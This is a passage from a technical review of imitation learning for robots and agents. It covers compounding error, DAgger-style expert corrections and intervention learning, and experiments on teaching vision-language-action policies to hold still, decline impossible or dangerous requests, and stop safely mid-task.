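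Spencer and colleagues also argued that the popular benchmarks of the time were in the easy regime, and found that plain cloning did very well on them. They explained the driving clones' habit of repeating the last action as a form of covariate shift, in which the clone's own decisions feed back into its inputs, rather than as a separate problem of causal confusion. They therefore wanted the learner to train on the situations that its own actions produce, whereas de Haan and colleagues tried to find the real cause of the expert's action.

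When no candidate policy matches the expert, the learner has to make some mistakes, and the recordings alone don't show which ones would do little harm. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) notes that such a learner may be unable to stay on the expert's path at all, but gives a condition on the set of candidates under which algorithms that interact with the task can still avoid quadratic growth. For the cup robot, the choice might be between a policy that sometimes holds needlessly and one that sometimes moves too soon, and both could have the same log loss.

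### Small errors in continuous commands

The run-level argument treats an action as either right or wrong. When commands are continuous, a clone departs slightly from the expert in every run, so the important question is whether these departures fade or grow.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that a clone's error can compound as 2^T over T steps, even when the robot and its surroundings respond smoothly and without randomness. Carrying out whole chunks of k actions reduces the growth to about (k + 1)^(T/k), if the clone fits the whole chunk well. Over 50 steps, chunks of ten reduce the factor from about 10¹⁵ to about 160,000. A policy that acts one step at a time but bases each action on an older observation gets the same reduction. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior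 Cloning* (2025) traces such growth to stability, which describes how sensitive a system is to small disturbances. For example, a heavy arm with good brakes may absorb a small error that would topple a cup balanced on a fingertip.

Both remedies have a drawback for restraint. If the cup robot carries out ten actions at ten per second without looking, it can't react for up to a second when the person pulls their hand back.

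In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested whether compounding error explains why robots do better with long stretches of blind execution. They suspected the reason was instead that human experts act on things they remember, while most robot policies see only the last one or two frames.

In their main simulated task, a robot arm screws a leg onto a table. One scripted expert acted only on the current and previous frames, which the clone could also see. A second followed the same script with humanlike habits added, such as pausing for a hidden number of steps, up to 16, before moving to the next stage. Clones of the first expert did best when they took a new observation after every action, while clones of the second expert and of a human operator did best when they executed a moderate number of actions between observations. Short-context policies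 trained on experts with memory often lined up the leg repeatedly without ever grasping or inserting it. As in the 84-frame wait, two frames don't show how long this has been going on.

Zeng and colleagues then tried to reduce compounding error directly. If it were the main reason blind execution helped, the best stretch should have become much shorter. They varied the number of demonstrations from 100 to 1,000. With 100, even clones of the memoryless expert did best when they carried out four actions at a time, so compounding error did matter. From 200 upward, more data made little difference. They also ran three rounds of a DAgger variant, starting with 200 demonstrations and adding 40 corrections per round. This shifted the best stretch slightly for clones of the memoryless expert and not noticeably for clones of the other expert. The corrections fixed missed insertions and poor screwing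 but not the idling and repeated lining up, probably because they came from an expert with the same hidden habits.

This is good evidence that compounding error is not the main cause in that task. But the tests of compounding error used one simulated task and measured only which length of blind execution worked best, an indirect sign of how errors grow. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* reached a different conclusion in another task, where long stretches of blind execution still helped even though the clone could see everything the expert used. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this experiment had too little data, or that its expert only seemed to act without memory. That expert succeeded about 70% of the time, and keeping only its successful runs can make its choices appear to depend on the past.

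The finding about 200 demonstrations may not apply to rare holds. A dataset of 1,000 runs contains only about ten examples of a situation that occurs in 1% of them. Ten examples is still in the range where compounding error mattered, even if the clone has plenty of data for everything else. Zeng and colleagues didn't test this, but it follows from their explanation that more data helps by covering more situations.

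They also gave the policies a longer memory, which helped with a task that depends on stopping in time. Two robot arms had to tip a bottle until exactly one pill fell out, then turn the bottle upright. A policy that saw two frames and carried out two actions at a time succeeded in 10 of 20 trials, and one that carried out eight at a time succeeded in 15. With eight frames of memory and two actions at a time, the policy succeeded in 18. Twenty trials leave a wide margin of error, but the simulated tasks showed the same pattern. With twelve frames, success in the pill task fell to 15 of 20, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to the extra data that a longer memory requires.

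## Can an expert who corrects the learner teach it when to hold back?

Recordings of a careful operator don't show a clone how to stop after a false start, but an expert who is available during training can say what they would do in the situations the learner gets into. These corrections can add examples of holding back that no demonstration contains, although the guarantees for this approach are weak when a single mistake is hard to undo.

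### How DAgger works

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger, which trains a policy in rounds:

1. In the first round, the expert usually does the task alone. Training on these recordings gives an ordinary clone.
2. In each later round i, the learner and the expert share control. At every step, the software carries out the expert's action with probability β_i and the learner's with probability 1 − β_i.
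3. Whoever acted, the expert labels every situation in the run with the action they would have taken.
4. The computer adds these pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. After the last round, the team keeps the policy that does best in validation.

The learner's actions determine which situations come up, but the computer never stores them as labels. Control passes to the learner as β falls, either to zero after the first round or gradually. If β halves each round, the learner makes half the decisions in round two and 94% in round five.

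Suppose the first round of the cup task produced 200 snapshots of the arm halfway across the table. In all of them, the person's hand was out and the operator kept moving the arm forward. In the second round, the learner acts alone and sets off while the person is reading. The arm is over the table for three seconds, or 30 snapshots, and the operator labels each snapshot "hold". These labels don't affect the arm during the run, but they go into the collection.

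Before this round, the rule "if the arm is halfway, keep going" fitted the data as well as "if the arm is halfway, keep going only when the hand is out". If each rule assigns a probability of 0.99 to the action it prescribes, each has a total loss of about 2 on the 200 snapshots. With the 30 new snapshots added, the first rule's loss is about 140 and the second's is 2.3.

The recordings already contained waits, but always with the arm in its resting place. The new pairs show the arm in the same place as in the old ones, but with a different hand position and a different correct action, much like the paired scenes used to test a clone. They also come from the learner's own mistakes, so they cover situations where its rule is wrong. The operator could instead label the snapshots "move back", and the clone would learn to retreat.

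The corrections also make holds more common in the data. Halfway across the table, their share rises from zero to 30 in 230, or 13%. A clone that ignored the hand would then hold at 13% of these moments, whether or not the person was ready. More holding after a round of corrections therefore doesn't prove that the clone has learned the condition. It can't learn the condition if the operator is reacting to something that the robot never observes.

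Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In a kart race on a track floating in space, a person steered with a joystick and a simple policy learned to steer from the screen image. Extra laps by the expert didn't reduce the clone's falls, because the laps were nearly identical and didn't show how to recover. After 15 rounds with one lap of data each, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, and its clone often got stuck against obstacles. DAgger's learner got stuck too, but it collected the expert's labels in those places and learned to get free.

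In both games, the learner gained something from the corrections that the recordings lacked, but not restraint. The kart moved at a fixed speed, so the learner couldn't slow it down, and Mario's problem was that he stood still.

### When the expert's hold doesn't stop the learner

Choosing at random between the operator's action and the learner's gives poor protection against a learner that moves when it should hold. If the learner chooses "forward" at every step and the operator chooses "hold", then with β at 0.5 the software carries out "hold" half the time. A hold doesn't undo the learner's last movement, so the arm still reaches the person, but at half speed.

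Actions that take a single step, such as opening the gripper, are even harder to prevent. If the learner tries to open it at each of the 40 snapshots in a four-second wait, and β is 0.9, the chance that it succeeds at least once is

1 − 0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 98.5%.

The operator has to stop every harmful action in time, because a single miss could hurt someone. A sensible team would train with an empty cup or in a simulator, though people may not react to an empty cup as they would to hot tea.

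Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argued in *HG-DAgger* that people also give worse labels when they aren't fully in control. If β, the chance that the human controls a given step, is zero, the human's steering never reaches the car. If β is between zero and one, control switches back and forth, which feels like a delay in the controls. Pilots who sense they have lost authority over an aircraft tend to overcorrect. In Kelly and colleagues' driving simulation, DAgger became unstable in later rounds, as the learner controlled more of the steps, and they suspect the labels had got worse. An operator whose "hold" has no effect on the arm might similarly start to label "pull back hard", which they wouldn't do if the arm responded.

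The expert can instead label the run afterward, with more time to think but less context. A picture of the arm halfway to a reader doesn't show whether the reader has just nodded. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) add in *ThriftyDAgger* that people struggle to judge the right action in situations they would never have got into themselves. The clone then learns from "hold" labels that are partly guesses.

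### Who decides that the expert takes over

Later methods leave one party in control for a stretch at a time. They differ mainly in how they decide when to switch.

SafeDAgger, which Zhang and Cho proposed in 2017, uses a learned predictor to estimate how far the learner's action is from the expert's, and calls the expert when the difference is large. Hoque and colleagues object that this distance is a poor measure of danger. A small difference can ruin a grasp, while a large one may be harmless when the gripper is moving through empty space. A threshold suited to large movements would also miss false starts, because creeping forward differs from holding still by only a few millimeters per step.

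In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), a human watches the learner, takes over when the situation looks unsafe, and hands control back once it is safe again. Only the pairs recorded during these takeovers are added to the training data. Kelly and colleagues tested this on a car that had to weave between parked cars, which were simulated for safety. All methods started from a clone trained on 10,000 labels. In the first 5,000 samples of the test drives, plain cloning left the road six times and had one collision, DAgger left the road once and had one collision, and HG-DAgger did neither. Kelly and colleagues caution that there were too few test drives for firm conclusions.

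HG-DAgger records little about waiting. When the learner waits correctly, the human has no reason to step in, so no pair enters the data. When it starts early, the human pulls the arm back and returns control as soon as the cup is safe, so the data gain a retreat and perhaps a short hold. DAgger would have labeled the whole wait. HG-DAgger also needs a human who can react in time, and Kelly and colleagues say it is unsuitable where people can't.

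ThriftyDAgger (2021) calls the human when a situation is either novel or risky. To measure novelty, it trains several policies on different samples of the data and checks how much their actions disagree. To measure risk, it estimates the learner's chance of failing the task. The user sets a budget, such as calling for help in 1% of steps, and the software chooses the thresholds to match. The learner regains control once its action is close to the human's and the risk has fallen below the median.

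Hoque and colleagues compared these rules on a simulated task in which a robot arm picks up a ring and threads it over a cylinder. They also tested LazyDAgger, a version of SafeDAgger with longer takeovers.

| Method | What triggers a takeover | Successes without help, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | No takeovers | 24 |
| SafeDAgger | Predicted difference from the expert's action | 24 |
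| LazyDAgger | The same, with longer takeovers | 48 |
| HG-DAgger | The human's judgment | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Novelty or risk | 73 |

Without either the novelty rule or the risk rule, ThriftyDAgger's score fell to 49. Some of the full method's lead over HG-DAgger may come from extra teaching, since the human supplied about 44 actions per successful training run, compared with 20 for HG-DAgger. In a separate test, ten people each supervised three robots at once. The robots completed 9.2 tasks on average with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger, where the people had to watch all three robots and decide when to step in.

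The risk estimate could be too high in tasks that require patience, because it discounts later success. A success k steps away counts as γᵏ, where γ is slightly below one. If γ is 0.99, a certain success gets an estimated risk of 33% after a 40-step wait and 87% after a 200-step wait. A robot that is right to wait for a slow reader would therefore be among the first to call for help. The estimate also wouldn't count a scald as a risk unless the definition of success ruled it out.

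None of the experiments with DAgger, HG-DAgger or ThriftyDAgger tested whether the learner held back when it should. They measured falls, distance, collisions and completed tasks. A robot trained with ThriftyDAgger can call for help after training, which is a form of abstention, and with this help it succeeded in all 20 trials. But a separate rule triggers those calls, so the robot didn't learn them by copying the expert. The trials also don't show how many calls were necessary.

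### Announcing the plan first

A learner can show the teacher its planned action before carrying it out, so the teacher can catch mistakes before they happen. In *ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025), a robot does this when it is uncertain, and the teacher can approve the action, replace it with a better one, or relabel it as the right action for a different command. The robot also presents some plans at random, so the teacher can catch mistakes the robot is confident about. Approved plans go into the training data as demonstrations. In the cup robot's case, the teacher could reject "hand over the cup" before the arm moved and prevent a spill.

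The method uses ready-made skills such as grasping or pushing, and the teacher corrects a bad plan by choosing the right skill and its settings. If "wait" isn't one of those skills, the teacher can reject the handover but has no correct action to put in its place. If the robot plans to pick up the wrong cup, the teacher can relabel the plan as a correct response to a request for that cup. This makes good use of the mistake, but it adds an example of acting to the demonstrations rather than one of holding back. The rejection is recorded separately as a score of −1, which adjusts how often the robot asks and which examples it rehearses.

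*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026) uses expert takeovers, as HG-DAgger does, but generates additional training examples from each one. The method estimates the policy's typical errors, shifts the recorded situations by similar amounts, and generates movements that lead back to the expert's path. In a simulated task of reaching a lever in a cramped engine room, this worked better than using the takeovers alone. Applied to a recorded hold, the same technique should produce examples of returning to the waiting position, which the robots that made false starts lacked.

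However, the policy predicts its actions in chunks, and Wang and Kantor discard any takeover shorter than one chunk. With chunks of 16 actions at ten per second, a one-second "wait" from the operator would be discarded. Their expert was also a planning program, and one of its reasons for stepping in was that the policy had not reached the goal after a set number of steps, so it would correct a patient policy as if it had failed.

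### What an intervention reveals

A learner can also use the timing of a supervisor's interventions as evidence. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) observes that people tend to take over where a robot has trouble entering a narrow, delicate part of a task, and gives extra weight to what they do there. This could help with the rare cases where the expert holds back, which have little influence when every state-action pair is weighted equally.

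Expert Intervention Learning goes further and also learns from the stretches that the supervisor lets pass. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Learning from Interventions* (2020), assume that a supervisor tolerates anything good enough and takes over as soon as it isn't. The learner has a score Q(s, a), which is low for good actions, and it always picks the action with the lowest score. Each run then sets three kinds of condition, where B is a fixed threshold:

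- Q(s, a) ≤ B for the learner's actions that the supervisor let pass.
- Q(s, a) > B for the learner's last few actions before the takeover.
- Q(s, a_E) < Q(s, a′) during the takeover, where a_E is the supervisor's action and a′ is any alternative.

The second condition supplies an example of what not to do, which ordinary cloning never has. If the cup robot sets off while the person is reading and the operator stops it, "move forward" gets a bad score in that situation, but the harmless alternatives don't.

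Spencer and colleagues also proved that a learner trained only on takeovers can copy every recovery perfectly and still do arbitrarily badly at avoiding the need for one. A cup robot trained this way could start too early every time and then pull back exactly as the operator does. In principle, a signal as simple as an emergency stop is enough to teach a learner to stay within the acceptable region, as far as its set of policies allows. This matters for restraint because people may know when to stop a robot without knowing what it should do instead. *RLIF* (2023), which treats interventions as a signal for reinforcement learning, notes that a person may correctly judge that a robot is acting badly even when they can't do the task well themselves.

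In the main test, a one-tenth-scale car had to take a sharp corner without hitting anything. Plain cloning still failed after 24 full demonstrations, or 1,680 samples. HG-DAgger needed 223 samples of human control and Expert Intervention Learning needed 311, but HG-DAgger's final policy weaved more. It scored 0.0217 on a measure of jerky steering, against 0.0135 for Expert Intervention Learning and 0.0114 for the human. Spencer and colleagues attribute this to HG-DAgger's data, which consisted largely of abrupt recoveries. Expert Intervention Learning also had the approved stretches of driving as examples of ordinary behavior.

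In the same way, the cup robot could learn that waiting is acceptable from steps where it waited and the supervisor approved, which HG-DAgger would leave out. But it is hard to tell which steps the supervisor objected to. Suppose the robot correctly holds still for 30 steps, then moves forward too early for six before the supervisor stops it. Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15 steps as bad, which suited a car that planned 15 steps ahead. Here that would mark nine correct holds as bad along with the six early movements. Marking only the last three steps would treat three of the early movements as approved.

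### What silence can mean

An operator's silence indicates approval only if the operator would have objected to a mistake. Suppose one in ten of the learner's decisions to set off is wrong, and the operator never stops a correct one. If the operator catches 80% of the wrong ones, a decision the operator lets pass has a 2.2% chance of being wrong. If the operator is distracted and catches only 30%, the chance is 7.2%. The algorithm records the same approval in both cases.

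Needless waiting is even less likely to draw a correction. A supervisor who steps in only to prevent harm will let the robot wait indefinitely, and the method will count the waiting as good enough. These interventions reduce rash actions but don't teach the robot when to go. An impatient supervisor discourages justified waiting, because every takeover during such a wait marks it as bad.

In simulation, Spencer and colleagues varied how readily the expert stepped in. Intervening too much kept the learner from making mistakes it could have learned from, while intervening too little gave it almost no guidance. *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021), a later version, tested an inconsistent expert, a program that often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike. Learning from interventions was faster than DAgger at first but then stopped improving. The simulated car in this test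 could only steer, not brake, so the result concerns inconsistent supervision in general and not decisions to stop.

One remedy is to model the supervisor. *RLIF* simulated experts who step in only with some probability, and only when the learner's action is worse than their own by a certain margin. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model how interventions arise, so the learner gets information about the quality of its action whether or not the supervisor steps in. They report learning a policy from a handful of interventions. Such a model could give less weight to the lack of an intervention when the supervisor often misses mistakes. It would still need a way to detect that the supervisor had stopped paying attention, and a log of interventions alone may not show that.

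### Corrections for language-model agents

Language models make it much easier to have an expert label everything, because the expert can be a larger model instead of a person, who would tire. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) applied DAgger to agents that fix software bugs. The students were two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model.

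The agent works in turns, each with some reasoning and a command, such as searching a file or editing code. At every turn, the software randomly picks either the student or the teacher to act, and it picks the teacher less often as training goes on. Whoever acts, the teacher writes the turn it would have taken, and the student trains on the teacher's turns with the usual log loss. In a second version, the student starts each task and the teacher finishes it.

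Li and colleagues compared this method with two other ways of learning from the same teacher. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the student trained on the teacher's own runs that passed the tests. In on-policy distillation, the student did the whole task alone, and the teacher then gave its probabilities for each token the student wrote. Early in training, a weak student often gets lost, so the teacher ends up scoring hopeless runs. Letting the teacher take some of the turns avoids this.

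The two kinds of correction also use different losses, which matters if the teacher seldom holds back. On-policy distillation minimizes the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ_a π(a | s) ln [π(a | s) / π_E(a | s)],

where π is the student and π_E the teacher. Suppose the teacher asks a clarifying question 10% of the time in some situation and starts editing otherwise. A student that almost never asks, say once in 10,000 times, has a divergence of about 0.10, and it can't get much worse than that by asking even less. Under DAgger's log loss, the same student does worse than a perfect copy by about 0.60 on average, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability of asking approaches zero. Log loss is therefore better at preserving a rare habit of asking, provided the teacher has one and the sampled labels include it.

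Li and colleagues tested the agents on 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports with test suites that can check the fixes. The last column is the tasks in which the agent submitted a patch minus the tasks it solved.

| Training | 8B: solved | 4B: solved | 4B: patch submitted | 4B: submitted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 7.7% | 11.2% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
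| SFT | 23.4% | 22.9% | 97.6% | 74.7% |
| On-policy distillation | 26.2% | 23.4% | 98.5% | 75.1% |
| DAgger | 29.8% | 27.3% | 97.9% | 70.6% |

Both students solved the most tasks when trained with DAgger. Li and colleagues also found direct evidence that DAgger reduced covariate shift. They measured how far the smaller student's choices diverged from the teacher's in situations the student itself had reached. With SFT, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126 as training continued, whereas with DAgger it stayed near 0.10.

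The benchmark measured only whether the agent fixed the bug, so an agent that correctly reported that it couldn't would have scored the same as one that submitted a broken patch. All three methods taught the smaller student to submit something almost every time, and the share of tasks that ended in a wrong patch rose from 41% to between 71% and 75%. But when the untrained model submitted nothing, about half of those runs had run out of turns, and most of the rest had overflowed the model's context or got stuck in a loop, so the model wasn't showing restraint.

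DAgger could in principle teach such an agent to stop. The procedure stores the teacher's label for every turn, whether or not the run passes the tests, so the data would keep a refusal that a test filter would discard. But the tasks would have to include some where stopping is right, and the teacher would have to recognize them. Even then, the labels would reflect which bugs the teacher can fix, which may differ from those the student can fix.

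## Do robot policies hold still once holding has been demonstrated?

Engineers can add examples of holding still to a robot's training data without a live expert, by pairing ordinary camera images with a command to stay put. Several teams tried this with vision-language-action (VLA) policies in 2025 and 2026. Their robots learned to hold still, but often under a simpler condition than the engineers intended.

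### Six policies with nothing to do

Jang and colleagues first tested policies whose training had never required them to hold still. They ran six trained versions of five VLA policies, all fine-tuned on LIBERO, in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks, such as opening a drawer or turning on the stove. Each policy ran from the same 200 starting arrangements, for up to 300 steps. After every step, the software checked whether the robot had completed any task. A run counted as a non-start only if the robot completed no task, touched nothing and kept its gripper within 5 cm of where it began.

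When given an empty instruction, the six policies started acting in all 1,200 runs. Five of them completed a task that nobody had requested in 30.5% to 94.0% of their runs. π0.5 had the highest rate, and most often put the bowl on the plate. The sixth, SmolVLA, completed a task in only 2.5% of its runs, but it touched the stove first in 198 of 200. The policies also started acting in every run when the instruction was "do something" or "xxx".

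The usual benchmark score would have hidden most of this, because it counts only the task paired with each starting arrangement. Given an empty instruction, a version of Nvidia's GR00T policy completed one of the ten tasks in 63% of 200 runs, but its benchmark score was 6.5%, which would suggest that it mostly did nothing.

### The instruction chooses the task but not the start

Two versions of GR00T also received other kinds of instruction, and the wording strongly affected what the robot did. When the instruction named a different task from the one the arrangement came from, they completed the named task in 92% and 96% of runs. With an empty instruction, they completed that task in only 3% and 5%.

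It had no effect on whether the robot moved. Given impossible requests such as "eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red", the two versions moved in all 400 runs and completed some real kitchen task in 61% and 73% of them. One version also received requests about objects that weren't in the kitchen, such as a refrigerator. That version never held still and completed a task in 63.5% of runs.

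The training data explain this pattern well. Different instructions are paired with different movements, so a policy has to use the instruction to predict the action. But every instruction is paired with some movement, and many teams delete the still frames. A policy that starts moving on any input fits such data perfectly, and the loss doesn't favor one that first checks whether there is a task to do.

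The finding that the instruction selects the task but does not start it comes from two policies with the same architecture, in a kitchen where all ten tasks are always possible. Where the layout reveals the task, the instruction may not select it either. Jang and colleagues cite other experiments in which policies still went for the usual object when the instruction named a different one.

### A sentence, a gate and examples of holding

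The team then tried three ways of keeping the arm still. The first was to open every instruction with a rule telling the robot to stay put unless it had a task. The rule never stopped the arm from starting to move under any of the six policies. Three of the policies completed more unrequested tasks than before, and SmolVLA's success on genuine instructions fell from 75.5% to 1.0%. The policies apparently treated the rule as more information about which task to do.

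The team tested only one wording, but Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) got a similar result with another in *ConflictVLA-Bench*. They prompted eight VLA policies to check whether an instruction made sense before following it. For one policy, π0-FAST, the prompt lowered the task completion rate by 20.8 percentage points when the instruction was faulty and by 38.8 points when it was valid, so it impaired the policy's performance generally.

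The second remedy is a gate outside the policy. At the start of a run, the software computes the policy's first chunk of actions twice from the same image and the same random noise, once with the given instruction and once with an empty one. If the distance between the two chunks is below a threshold τ, the arm stays still for the whole run. The team set τ so that 95% of the differences caused by random noise alone would fall below it.

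For five of the six policies, the gate kept the arm still in at least 96% of runs without a real task and wrongly blocked at most 5% of genuine instructions. With π0.5, however, it blocked 22% of genuine instructions and let through 34% of the "xxx" runs. The blocked instructions came mostly from three tasks, one of which was the task π0.5 tends to do without being told. An instruction to do what the policy would do anyway hardly changes the first chunk, so the gate can't distinguish it from no instruction.

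The gate measures whether the instruction changes the first movement, and an impossible request may well change it. The team tested the gate only on genuine, empty, vague and nonsense instructions, not on impossible ones.

It also has to decide at the start. In one GR00T version, the action chunks for two different genuine instructions were closer together than τ in 11% of comparisons on the first image and in 95% by step 75. By then, the policy was mostly continuing what it had started, and a new instruction made little difference.

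The third remedy was to demonstrate holding still. The team fine-tuned GR00T on 200 ordinary demonstrations, but in 15% of the training samples it replaced the instruction with an empty string, a neutral sentence or random letters, and the action with staying still. It repeated the training with three random seeds. It also trained a control model the same way but without the replacements. The table compares the remedies on GR00T. The middle column gives the range across the empty, vague and nonsense inputs. For the models trained to hold, the range also includes six new neutral sentences.

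| Remedy | Non-starts when there was no task | Success on genuine instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 92.5% |
| Written sentence | 0% | 88.0% |
| Gate | 98.5–100% | 91.5% |
| Hold examples, seed 0 | 87.5–100% | 95.0% |
| Hold examples, seed 1 | 1.0–57.0% | 91.5% |
| Hold examples, seed 2 | 25.0–81.0% | 94.0% |

The non-start rates understate how well the hold examples worked. In 1,800 runs with empty, vague or nonsense instructions, the three models never completed a task, whereas the control did so in more than 60% of its runs. The three models touched nothing in at least 98% of runs, but they often failed to stay exactly in place. A steady drift of 0.17 mm per step crosses the 5 cm threshold within 300 steps. This may not matter much for a robot alone at a bench, but it is a problem when the robot is holding a cup of tea that drifts toward someone's lap, even if the cup never gets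 there.

The models also stayed still when given neutral sentences they had never seen, such as "the sky is blue", so they had learned more than a list of phrases. But when the request named an absent object, all three models moved in every run and completed a task in 66–70% of runs, about the same as the control.

In the training data, the robot moved in response to every sentence that looked like a command and held still only for inputs that didn't. The rule "hold unless this looks like a command" fits those data as well as "hold unless there is a task you can do". The models learned the first rule instead of the second, so they relied on the wrong condition for holding still, like the clone that waits for the laptop to close.

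### Examples of requests to turn down

The next step is to add requests that look like commands but should be declined. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RationalVLA*, made more than 14,000 of them, mostly by editing the labels of existing recordings. For example, "go push the blue block" becomes "go push the orange block" in a scene without an orange block. Other requests are for movements the arm can't make, or for something unsafe. The model learns to answer with an apology and a rejection marker in place of the marker that sets the arm in motion.

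In sequences that opened with a defective request, the system beat its competitors by 14.5% on success rate for the last tasks. The benchmark excludes the defective request from this score, so the figure mainly reflects how well the robot carried on with the valid tasks afterward.

In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA policy on pairs of valid and false-premise requests. They report that its accuracy in detecting false premises improved by 58.89% over the baselines. The hold-still training lacked such pairs. When the data include both kinds of request, the form of the sentence no longer predicts the right response, so the model has to compare the request with the scene.

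Holding still is easiest when the robot can tell from one look at the scene that it should. In *VLN-NF* (2026), a robot has to find an object in a building, and sometimes the object isn't there. The robot can't tell this from a single view, so it has to search before giving up. Simply adding a "not found" action can make it give up too early.

### Telling refusal from inability

A robot that fails to do something dangerous may have held back, or it may lack the skill. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with pairs of tasks that need almost the same movements, where one task is safe and the other is dangerous. For example, the robot puts a power bank on a tray or on a stove, or inserts an object into a harmless slot or a power socket. If it can do the safe task but doesn't do the dangerous one, lack of skill is unlikely to be the reason.

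Success rates alone are still too crude, so the benchmark also records two earlier stages. An attempt means the gripper came within 10 cm of the relevant object. A commit means the gripper or the object reached a position where harm was imminent, even if the robot then fumbled. A robot that commits and then drops the fork beside the socket clearly hasn't refused the dangerous task, though one that never attempts it may have.

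The team trained four VLA policies on 1,000 expert demonstrations, all of safe tasks. As the policies got better at the safe tasks, they also got better at the dangerous ones. At the end of training, π0 succeeded in 36% of safe runs and 33% of dangerous ones, and it reached the commit stage in 61% of the dangerous runs. OpenVLA-OFT completed only about 6% of the dangerous tasks, but it also completed only about 7% of the safe ones, so it was much less skilled than π0 and hardly more careful.

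Hou and colleagues found the same ambiguity with faulty instructions. They looked at tasks that a policy completed when given a valid instruction but failed when given a faulty one. In the failed runs, the arm still covered on average 59–74% as much of the distance to the original object as in the valid run, depending on the policy, and its movements were only 13–37% smaller. In many of these failures, the robot reached for the object and missed. The runs varied widely around these averages, so some may have been closer to stopping.

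*HazardArena* also tested program-generated demonstrations of refusal, in which the robot begins the task, approaches the relevant area and returns to its home position before the commit stage. The team mixed these with an equal number of safe demonstrations. For π0, commits on dangerous tasks fell from 61% to 6%, while success on safe tasks stayed at 36%, which suggests that the policy had not become reluctant to move in general.

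The same training worked on a real robot arm. Across five families of tasks, with 100 trials per instruction, the share of dangerous tasks completed fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, while success on safe tasks went from 46.0% to 47.4%. In the most striking case, the robot handed a dangerous object to a soft mannequin standing in for a baby in 82 of 100 trials before the refusal training and in none afterward. This is strong evidence that a robot can copy when to refuse, at least for the kinds of dangerous requests it has seen the expert refuse.

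In simulation, most of the remaining failures occurred in pairs whose safe and dangerous versions looked or sounded alike. The policies refused reliably when the danger had an obvious marker, such as a stove or a socket. They were less reliable when the danger depended on the role an object played, as in the simulated version of the handover to a baby.

### Stopping a task already under way

Most of these tests start with an idle arm, but in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested policies partway through a task. They trained policies based on OpenVLA-OFT not to do one particular task, such as turning on the stove. Then they let the original policy begin that task and transferred control to the retrained one, either ten steps after the robot's first command to close the gripper (an early takeover) or halfway between that command and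 the end of the task (a midway takeover).

One of the policies had trained on refusals like those in *HazardArena*, in which the arm returns to its home position. It never turned on the stove from a normal start, but it turned it on in 97.5% of runs after an early takeover and in all runs after a midway takeover. A policy that holds from the beginning never reaches the later situations, so a test that starts there can't show how it would act in them. This is covariate shift again, but here the gap appears because the robot behaved well early on.

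An unfinished task isn't necessarily a safe one. In another task with the same policy, the robot was not supposed to put a wine bottle on a rack. After a midway takeover, it never did, so a score that counts only completed tasks would show perfect restraint. But 65% of the runs included a drop or a fall.

A robot can drop an object without moving its arm. The arm usually receives a change in position as its command, so zero keeps it still. The gripper receives a target, open or closed, with no neutral value. The gate that Jang and colleagues tested kept the arm still and the gripper open. This is harmless at the start of a run, when the gripper is empty, but the same command halfway through a handover would drop the object.

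State-Aware Fallback Imitation, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, therefore makes the hold depend on what the robot is doing at that moment. It takes demonstrations of the forbidden task and keeps their images and instructions, but rewrites the actions. For each chunk of eight actions, every target becomes

(0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, g₁).

The six zeros mean no movement or rotation of the arm, and g₁ is the gripper command the expert gave at the first step of the original chunk. If the expert was gripping the bottle then, the policy is trained to stay still and keep gripping. Training minimizes the average absolute error on these holds plus the average absolute error on ordinary demonstrations of the other tasks, with equal weight.

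Across three groups of LIBERO tasks, the share of takeovers that ended with the forbidden task completed fell from 99.7% to 1.3%, and there were no drops or falls. Success on the other tasks was between 93.1% and 96.9%, at most 2.3 percentage points below the original policy. In the two groups where the team tracked the held object, it ended an average of 3.1 cm from its position at takeover, compared with 27.6 cm for the policy that had learned to go home.

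### Where the holds have to be

The team also varied which frames received hold labels. The first two columns of figures show how often the robot completed the forbidden task after a takeover, in the Spatial and Object groups of LIBERO tasks. The last column shows its success on other tasks in both groups.

| Frames labeled as holds | Forbidden task completed, Spatial | Forbidden task completed, Object | Success on other tasks |
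|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.3%, 96.7% |
| Only before the gripper first closes | 100.0% | 98.7% | 98.9%, 93.1% |
| The same number, spread over the whole task | 0.6% | 0.6% | 98.1%, 93.6% |
| Only after the gripper closes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.8%, 95.0% |
| All | 3.4% | 0.3% | 96.9%, 93.1% |
| All, without training on other tasks | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0%, 0% |

When all the demonstrated holds came from the beginning of the task, the robot learned not to begin, but the holds had almost no effect once the task was under way. When the same number of holds was spread over the whole task, the robot stopped nearly every time, so the difference came from where in the task the holds were. The cup robot's operator only waits with the arm in its resting place, so recordings of that operator resemble the second row of the table.

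The last row shows a clone that learned only to hold still. It is nearly perfect on the forbidden task and useless for everything else, like the motionless cup robot. Learning when to hold still required examples of both holding and acting.

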